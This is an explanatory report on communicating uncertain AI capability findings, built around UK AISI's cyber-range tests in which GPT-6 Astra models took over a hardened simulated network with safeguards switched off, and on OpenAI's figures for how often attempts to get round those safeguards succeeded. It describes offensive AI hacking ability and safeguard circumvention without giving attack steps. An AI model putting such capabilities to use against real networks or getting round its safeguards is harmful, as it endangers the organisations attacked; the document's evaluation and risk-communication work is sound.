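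Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for its partners included up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did notably better than those tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws matter.

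The security company XBOW called Mythos Preview a major advance but found that an agent based on GPT-5.5 could often do as well for less money if it had more time. This weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means a second company already had a model with similar abilities.

The critics had a good case against treating Mythos Preview as a sudden jump in every kind of hacking ability, but a much weaker one against AISI, which had claimed only that the model could take over small, weakly defended networks. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were more than hype, and that if they became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

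### The Zero Energy result

In April, AISI promised more difficult tests with hardened and defended networks. It announced the first results from one of these tests on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

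*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range with separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. AISI planted no weak route this time. It gave the models one goal, administrative control of the research area, and let them choose how to reach it.

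| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate below 100%, but chance can't explain the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence about its limits, since AISI thought the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

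AISI was also struck that the models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It hadn't seen this in its ranges before. A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that the growing risk was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as Martin reported. That may still be true of real attacks, but it was no longer safe to assume that the newest models couldn't invent new ways to attack.

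A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting new flaws, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI said that its results supported the Critical rating, particularly on the second criterion.

An earlier outside test by the security company Irregular found less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two findings conflict only if "hardened" means the same thing in both. Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but it lacked some defences that a fully hardened company would have. Irregular also tested evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The newer model had therefore improved at attacking but was not noticeably better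 at avoiding detection, which Zero Energy did not test.

### How the conditions affect the Zero Energy result

Like any in-between finding, this one needs separate adjustments for each condition, and they don't all point the same way.

| Condition | Effect on the apparent risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates it for the public product | Ordinary users face refusals and monitoring |
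| No security team | Overstates it for companies that have one | Nobody could notice the attack and cut it off |
| A Windows protection for passwords switched off | Overstates it for companies that use it | It didn't work well in the simulation |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Overstates it for companies that update promptly | Later fixes were missing |
| Setup error that gave internal access | Overstates it for attackers outside the network | The models could skip breaking in |
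| Narrow goal | Overstates the damage | Gaining control is not yet theft or disruption |
| Small network without cloud services | Could do either | There were fewer ways in, but less to find a way through |
| No staff and no ageing systems | Understates it for many organisations | Attackers often exploit both |
| No internet access | Understates it | A real attacker could look things up and download tools |
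| No human help, and limited effort on tools and budget | Understates it | More of each could improve the results |

The setup error matters most for how the result is described publicly. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. They had no login details, but AISI accepted that they had in effect started with a foothold. Several reports said that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke into" the network, but it is more accurate to say that it took over a network it could already partly reach. The next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and another with a foothold inside, so that AISI can measure the two stages separately.

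The effect of switching off the safeguards is easier to estimate, at least roughly. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden cyber help and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so about one request in twelve still got through to Astra. A long attack needs many answers in a row, so an attacker would probably run into a refusal quickly, unless one wording worked every time. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader cyber help. Those measures would not restrict the use of an open-weight model with the same abilities.

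The strongest reason for alarm is that two models solved the network the first time AISI used it, even though it followed many good practices, contained no deliberate weakness and was supposed to remain difficult for some time. The median cost was $168, so money would hardly limit the number of attempts. The main reason not to overstate the result is that nobody tried to stop the models. Zero Energy had no real-time incident response, although AISI had said in April that it planned to use ranges that did. AISI wrote that the test couldn't show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

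Together, these facts suggest that an organisation with reasonable protections but no one watching its network should assume that a determined attacker with an unrestricted model of this quality could take it over after gaining a foothold. The result doesn't support the same conclusion about a company whose security staff respond within minutes, and it can't show how many attackers will have such a model.

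### The NCSC's call for action

On the same day, the NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), with a subtitle that extended the warning to all organisations. AISI included the safeguards caveat in the opening paragraphs of its announcement and in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Someone who read only the titles of AISI's announcement and the NCSC's response would learn that the models had beaten AISI's hardest test and that a response was urgent, but not the conditions of the test.

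In its article, the NCSC warned readers not to treat the results as proof that AI can already break into every well-protected network reliably, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This caveat is sensible but not very informative, because a reader could accept it and still believe that AI can usually break into most companies' networks. AISI's list of missing defences is more useful, since a company can compare it with its own network.

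The NCSC also went further than AISI, saying it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This estimate rests partly on the security that the NCSC usually sees in companies, which tests on a simulated network can't measure. It is a reasonable judgement for the NCSC to make, but "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%, so it does little to help a government estimate the number of victims. The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone is available to respond.

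Under the advice, organisations should first reduce what they expose to the internet and fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days. They should also take old systems offline if they can't maintain them, and strengthen the rest of their network, for instance by replacing passwords with passkeys and keeping tested backups. The NCSC said any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

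The first priority was the edge of the network, even though the setup error had let the models skip that part of the attack. The advice can still follow from the result, because preventing a foothold becomes more valuable if an attacker who has one can take over a network for $168. Other evidence also supported acting, including the surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had already reported a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

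Advice can be sound even when the forecast behind it is very uncertain. Suppose better precautions would cost a company £20,000 and a serious attack would cost it £1 million. The precautions are worth buying if they lower the chance of such an attack by more than two percentage points, and the company doesn't need to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against it 12 times out of 12. Advising everyone to fix flaws within hours is harder to justify, because small firms may not have the staff and a rushed update can break a working system.

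The NCSC based the deadline in its advice on when open-weight models were likely to catch up. Citing AISI's work, it said they were four to six months behind the frontier and would probably have comparable cyber abilities during 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a lag of that length would mean open models match it between March and May 2027. The NCSC's "during 2027" sensibly allows for a longer delay, since AISI had said in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps. If they do, the first row of the table above will no longer be reassuring, and any remaining protection will have to come from the targets' own defenses.

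### What the press reported

The detail reported most often was the time of the fastest run. Two articles put it in their headlines: *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or longer, about three times as long as the fastest. Constantin mentions in the line below the headline that the safeguards were off, and gives the median time and cost later in the article.

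Some outlets compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network, including The News International in the opening paragraphs of *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

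AISI itself described the results dramatically. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests, and that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". His post didn't mention any of the test conditions. The news agency AFP included AISI's surprise in the opening of its story, which Geo News ran as *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). CNA's summary of the same story stressed the models' original research. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) emphasized in its headline how quickly the models beat the test. All these details are accurate, and AISI's surprise shows how poorly experts can predict progress, but it doesn't show how many companies attackers will break into.

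The articles themselves often included the main caveats. The Chinese business outlet Yicai also put the five hours in its headline, but its article, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), had a separate section on the limits, under a heading that said real attacks aren't so easy. It covered the disabled safeguards, the small network, the missing security team and the setup error. The article also quoted the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said that the recommended measures weren't new but the urgency was. Thesis9 covered the same four conditions and explained which of them could have affected the result in either direction.

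Both left out the disabled Windows protection and the missing security updates, which Zorz included for security specialists. These details were too technical for most general readers, but an IT manager can change these conditions most easily, by turning the protection on and installing the updates.

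## Writing and publishing a finding that lies between

Reporters can pass on only the caveats they know about, so a government with an in-between finding has to decide what to say in its first few sentences, what to leave for the technical report, and what to leave out because the evidence doesn't support it.

The government's announcement should state what the model did, under which conditions, and what nobody tested. It should estimate the likelihood of real harm separately, because that estimate rests on different evidence from the test result and readers easily mistake one for the other. It should also say how confident the government is in the estimate, what each group of readers should do, and what would change the assessment.

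Suppose a government institute tests Heron, a model from a company called Larkfield. The testers switch off its safeguards, give it a staff login and leave a simulated office network undefended. Heron takes over the network in 9 of 20 attempts. Each attempt costs about £90. The median successful attempt takes 11 hours and the fastest takes three. Heron succeeds once in another 20 attempts, in which automatic alerts can cut off the attack. The institute hasn't tested the version of Heron that the public can use.

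### Stating the result and its limits

The main conditions belong in the same sentence as the result, or in the next one. If they come three paragraphs later, an editor can cut them and leave a claim that still looks complete. The full list can go in the technical report.

The list of gaps in testing should be short enough for people to read, so it should focus on those that could change a reader's decision. For Heron, these are the public version, attackers without a login, and networks with security staff. General disclaimers are less useful, though a few are worth including. In its trends report, UK AISI tells readers not to treat the results as a forecast and says it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the science is too young for tests to certify a system as safe, and that nobody should make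 strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Technical reports often omit details that outsiders need. Experts from government, companies and universities helped to develop STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used it to check the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met it for the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and saying what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong.

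Small omissions can hide a large change. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test that required models to pick one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version that required models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

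The comparison has limits. All three reports came out before the standard did, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Deciding whether a report meets a criterion also takes some judgement. STREAM doesn't cover cyber ranges, but most of its questions apply to them too. For Heron, the institute should publish the exact model version, the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts, and the results with and without alerts. It should also say how skilled people do on the same network, since 9 out of 20 means little if a competent student succeeds every time.

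The most useful item to add is the missing statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong. The institute could write that it will withdraw its conclusion about undefended networks if Heron fails on three other networks of similar difficulty. It should set this condition before it sees the results, and say that it did.

### What a reasonable worst case can and can't tell people

British governments have long had to explain worst-case figures to the public. Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for every risk in the national risk assessment. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), an MP describes this as the worst that might realistically happen, "rather than a prediction of what will happen". Under one version of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), evidence of a 1-in-100,000 chance of a risk occurring in the next year was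 generally enough to include it.

On 16 July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, a briefing by England's Chief Medical Officer led to reports that 65,000 people in the UK could die in the worst case. About 30 had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* (2011). *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's health ministers, gives a known total of 457 deaths by March 2010, which means the planning figure was 142 times the known total.

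The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that the warnings had proved far too pessimistic. That treats the figure of 65,000 as a forecast, but it described an unlikely scenario, and a mild pandemic is no evidence that the planners misjudged it. Still, most people heard only the number, and nobody can judge such a figure without knowing how likely the planners thought it was.

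The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee blamed the concept as well as the press. UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011) quotes its chair, Andrew Miller, who said that such scenarios were "potentially misleading as people think they describe something that is likely to happen". The committee wanted the government to tell people about the range of possibilities and the "most probable scenarios". It also accepted that the 65,000 figure had been useful to the National Health Service (NHS) and other emergency responders, who have to plan for more than the most likely outcome.

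Hine judged the overall response proportionate and effective, but she observed that officials who lack information in an emergency tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. The alternative is to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. Hine wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two. The most likely outcome may be unknown at first. In 2009, for example, the early modelling had too little data to be reliable.

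Covid-19 showed that governments may not act on a worst-case figure even when they have one. PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock Was Warned Of 'Reasonable Worst-Case Scenario' Of 820,000 UK Deaths* quotes the former health secretary as saying that the government's emergency committee approved the 820,000 figure on 31 January 2020. Yet the chair of the Covid Inquiry called February a "lost month". Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the chair's finding that all four UK governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared.

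Part of the problem was that the UK's planning relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. NHS Providers (2024) lists this first among five flaws that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in the planning. Officials had known about this kind of weakness for years. Notes from a 2014 Cabinet Office review, also among the Inquiry's evidence, record complaints about "tunnel vision" and about leaving out the most likely scenario, along with the remark that "reasonable is a judgement call". The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

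A worst-case AI test is even further from a forecast than the 65,000 figure was. That figure was at least an estimate of deaths, while Heron's 9 out of 20 is a count of successes on a practice network. To estimate harm from that count, analysts also need to know how capability would lead to harm. UK AISI says it can't turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, which often requires highly sensitive information about attackers. So in Britain, the NCSC is a better source for estimates of harm than the testers. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) projects the threat to 2028 and draws partly on classified intelligence.

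For Heron, the analysts might publish three scenarios for the UK up to the end of 2027. The probabilities are invented. Because they add up to 100%, the analysts have to say how much weight the worst case deserves.

| Organisations seriously disrupted by attacks of this kind | Probability | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 70% | Safeguards hold and free models lag behind |
| 100 to 5,000 | 27% | A free model matches Heron |
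| More than 5,000 | 3% | Criminals sell such attacks as a service |

A hospital network might plan for the bottom row, because it can't risk being wrong. A shop would do better to start with the top two rows.

### Words for probability

Most estimates like these depend on judgement, and an exact figure such as 27% can look more scientific than it is. British intelligence analysts therefore use a standard set of words, each with a fixed range of probabilities. The table gives the ranges from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), with examples from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

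| Term | Probability | How the NCSC used it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Not used |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences don't keep up |
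| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Capable open models make it easier to build attack tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals make more use of AI by 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Attackers already use AI to improve existing methods |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate, or at least harmless, because analysts can rarely tell 22% from 25%. The NCSC says it uses the scale for every judgement it makes. Many of its judgements also have a date and some state an assumption, so people can later check whether they came true. Its "unlikely" judgement about automated attacks is worth checking now that two models have taken over a protected simulated network without human help. That result doesn't prove the judgement wrong, because the network was simulated and events with a 30% chance do happen. But if the NCSC's "unlikely" events happened half the time, it would need to choose its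 words differently.

The words help only if everybody uses them the same way. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts express uncertainty in many ways and may use some phrases differently from the official guidance. The NCSC's December phrase "possible – perhaps likely" has a similar problem, since "possible" isn't on the scale. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to explain any alternative wording.

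Headlines are a bigger problem because they can change or omit a stated probability. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), said the UK was "facing" such attacks within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will face" in its headline and "likely" in its summary. On the official scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, so the ABC headline overstated the judgement and the summary understated it. An agency that wants journalists to keep the probability should put it in its own headline.

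This scale is unsuitable for putting a capability score into words. Heron succeeded in 45% of attempts, which falls under "realistic possibility". But "there is a realistic possibility that Heron can take over an office network" is wrong as a statement about capability, because Heron did it nine times. It also has no basis as a statement about harm, because the test didn't measure how many people will try. The term would also depend on whether the analyst counted single attempts or series of attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a 45% chance of success, an attacker who makes five has a 95% chance of at least one success, which would make the same result "almost certain".

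The scale is meant for judgements that don't come from counting, so analysts should report the count when there is one. The scale is also too coarse for rare catastrophes. "Remote chance" covers both a 4% risk and a 1-in-100,000 risk, though the first is 4,000 times greater, so analysts should give a rough number for these risks.

Confidence is separate from probability. The UK government has analysts rate it as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Confidence in the Heron estimate would be low, because there are few records of such attacks and the models change every few months. Low confidence means that new evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction, not that the harm is less likely. The announcement should include what kind of evidence would help.

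### Does admitting uncertainty damage trust?

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They all rated their trust from 1 to 7.

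| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, but the vague sentence lowered both. Across the first four experiments combined, a range did slightly reduce trust in the number, by about a quarter as much as the sentence did, but had almost no effect on trust in the source. The pattern was similar for immigration figures, and people's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

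The last experiment used a live *BBC News* article about unemployment in October 2019. About 1,500 readers saw one of three versions. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it about as much.

Other results also matter for anyone drafting an announcement. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure didn't make people think it was any less certain, so those words don't work as a caveat. Doubling the width of the range didn't make people see more uncertainty either, so readers may not notice that the 23% to 68% interval for Heron's 9 out of 20 is very wide unless somebody tells them. Stating uncertainty never increased trust, so officials should do it because it is accurate, not to gain trust.

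These experiments were about present facts, while an AI announcement is partly about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) partly filled this gap in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They found much the same pattern with a Covid-19 statistic among 10,519 people in 12 countries, and then with both current and projected deaths among 2,309 people in the UK. However, they cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range.

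Neither team tested a list of caveats such as missing defenders and disabled safeguards. Those caveats concern the quality and relevance of the evidence, while the experiments covered only uncertainty in the number itself. The research supports replacing "there is some uncertainty" with a range. It doesn't show how the public will react to five caveats in a row, so a government would benefit from testing its draft on a few hundred people first.

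### Advice for each audience, and a date for the next look

PharmaTimes reports that in 2009 the British Medical Association told MPs doctors had felt "overwhelmed" by messages about swine flu from various bodies. Key advice had got lost among emails that often repeated each other. The MPs suggested a single website for each emergency, for both the public and responders. An AI finding similarly needs one page that links to separate advice for different readers.

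Each piece of advice should follow from the finding or from other evidence the government can cite. In the invented test, alerts cut Heron's successes from nine to one, so telling small firms to turn on alerts is reasonable. Larger companies need the full list of test conditions. Operators of essential services may need the worst-case scenario and a private briefing. The right advice for households may be that nothing has changed. Saying so is useful because people who hear about a powerful hacking model may otherwise waste effort on the wrong precautions or stop taking any.

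A figure meant for hospital planners will reach the newspapers, as the 65,000 did. If the government shares a worst case with anyone outside a secure briefing, it should have a public explanation ready that includes the probability.

The announcement should also name the events that would raise or lower the estimate and set a date for the next review, whether or not any of those events happens. Without a date, an old warning can stay online long after the model has changed. For Heron, the estimate should rise if a free model matches it or if investigators confirm a series of real attacks, and fall if tests show that ordinary alerts stop the attack on several different networks.

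### Hard choices

The best argument for waiting to publish until fixes are ready is that a warning also reaches attackers, who may act on it faster than a small company can. Early results are also more likely to be wrong. UK AISI describes light automated tests that take one to two weeks including checks but have low accuracy, and thorough tests that can take several weeks. But organisations can't protect themselves against a threat they haven't heard of, and criminals may discover it anyway. Delay can also harm people, as it did in February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

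A simple model helps to separate the cases. Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks by *m*, and a share *s* of the possible targets protect themselves because of it. If the protection works and attackers choose targets at random, early publication reduces harm when:

**m × (1 − s) < 1**

If publication triples the number of attacks, more than two-thirds of targets have to protect themselves before it does any good. The share must be even higher if attackers look for unprotected targets, as they do in practice. Describing an unfixed software flaw could easily increase attacks a lot. News that a model is good at hacking probably increases them only a little, since anyone with access can discover this by trying. It therefore makes sense to announce the general finding as soon as somebody has checked it, but to hold back specific flaws until a fix is ready or a fixed deadline passes.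 The deadline matters because a developer might otherwise delay forever.

**Reports should withhold dangerous details.** Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and a government will convince more people of an alarming result if it shows its work. But a recipe for an attack can't be withdrawn once it is public. Most of the details that readers need to interpret a result aren't the ones that attackers want. For example, knowing that the network had no defenders helps a company judge the result but doesn't help a criminal. The prompts, the attack steps and the method for removing safeguards could. AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. Reed and colleagues count a withheld detail as reported if the developer says that it is sensitive and a third party vouches for it, which seems a fair compromise as long as the third party is free to disagree.

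When a finding is about a model already in public use, the government should usually name the developer, because customers' need to know outweighs the drawbacks. A company that uses Heron needs to know that the finding is about Heron. Naming the model also gives Larkfield a reason to improve it and spares other developers from suspicion. There are still strong reasons not to name it. Developers often give governments early access voluntarily, sometimes with safeguards off, and they may stop if cooperating brings them bad publicity. Naming one model can also suggest that its rivals are safe when nobody has tested them. AISI's trends report avoids comparing named developers, which suits a report about the direction of the whole field. If the government does name a model, it should say which others it tested in the same way, and let the developer correct facts but not conclusions. If the model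 is still unreleased, a private warning may be enough, provided the developer fixes the problem before release.

**False alarms and false reassurance can both do harm.** One argument for erring towards alarm is that precautions often cost little compared with a disaster. Hine considered the UK's pandemic preparations good value because vaccines cost little relative to the lives they could save. But if 60% of firms act on a first warning, and each false alarm makes a fifth of those firms ignore the next one, only 38% will act on the third. Needless fear can also harm people, which is an argument for erring towards reassurance, but reassurance is hard to take back once somebody has relied on it.

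Much of this conflict disappears when a government separates its forecast from its advice, since a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if serious harm is unlikely. The government shouldn't exaggerate the forecast to get people to follow the advice, or soften the advice because the forecast is mild. When the precaution is expensive, the conflict remains, and ministers have to decide openly whether they would rather risk paying for a precaution that proves unnecessary or going without one that proves necessary.

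### A worked statement

A hurried press office might announce the Heron result like this:

> AI can now take over British companies. In government tests, Larkfield's Heron broke into a company network in three hours for £90, and it is likely to succeed almost half the time. In the worst case, attackers could hit more than 5,000 organisations. These figures are somewhat uncertain. All organisations must urgently strengthen their defences. Larkfield's safeguards mean ordinary users have nothing to fear.

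Most of the numbers are accurate, but every sentence needs correcting.

| Wording | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "take over British companies" | Heron took over one simulated network with no defenders | Describe the network and its missing defences |
| "broke into" | The testers gave it a login | Say so |
| "just three hours" | That was the fastest attempt, and the median was 11 hours | Leave out the time, which changes nobody's decision here |
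| "likely to succeed almost half the time" | It turns a test score into a prediction | Give the count, 9 of 20 |
| "more than 5,000 organisations" | The analysts gave this a 3% chance | Lead with a more probable outcome and its likelihood |
| "some uncertainty" | It lowers trust without informing anyone | Give a range, a confidence rating and the reason for it |
| "urgently strengthen their defences" | Nobody can tell what to do | Name an action for each audience |
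| "nothing to fear" | Nobody tested the public version | List it among the things not tested |

The draft also omits the result with alerts, which is the most useful fact for a small firm, and it does not cover what would change the assessment. The corrected version gives a range for the estimate of harm but not for the 9 out of 20. The interval for that result, 23% to 68%, belongs in the technical report because readers could mistake it for the odds of a real attack.

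> **AI model can take over a simulated office network that nobody is defending**
>
> In November, Larkfield's AI model Heron took over a simulated office network in 9 of 20 attempts. We had switched off its safeguards and given it a staff login, and nobody was defending the network. When automatic alerts could stop an attack, Heron succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts. We have not tested the public version of Heron or a network with security staff. We think it unlikely (25–35%) that attacks of this kind will seriously disrupt 100 or more UK organisations by the end of 2027. Our confidence is low because we have few records of real attacks. We recommend that small organisations turn on automatic alerts this week, and that those with security teams compare their defences with our technical report. Our advice to households has not changed. We will raise our estimate if a free model matches Heron or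 real attacks increase, and will review it by 1 March.
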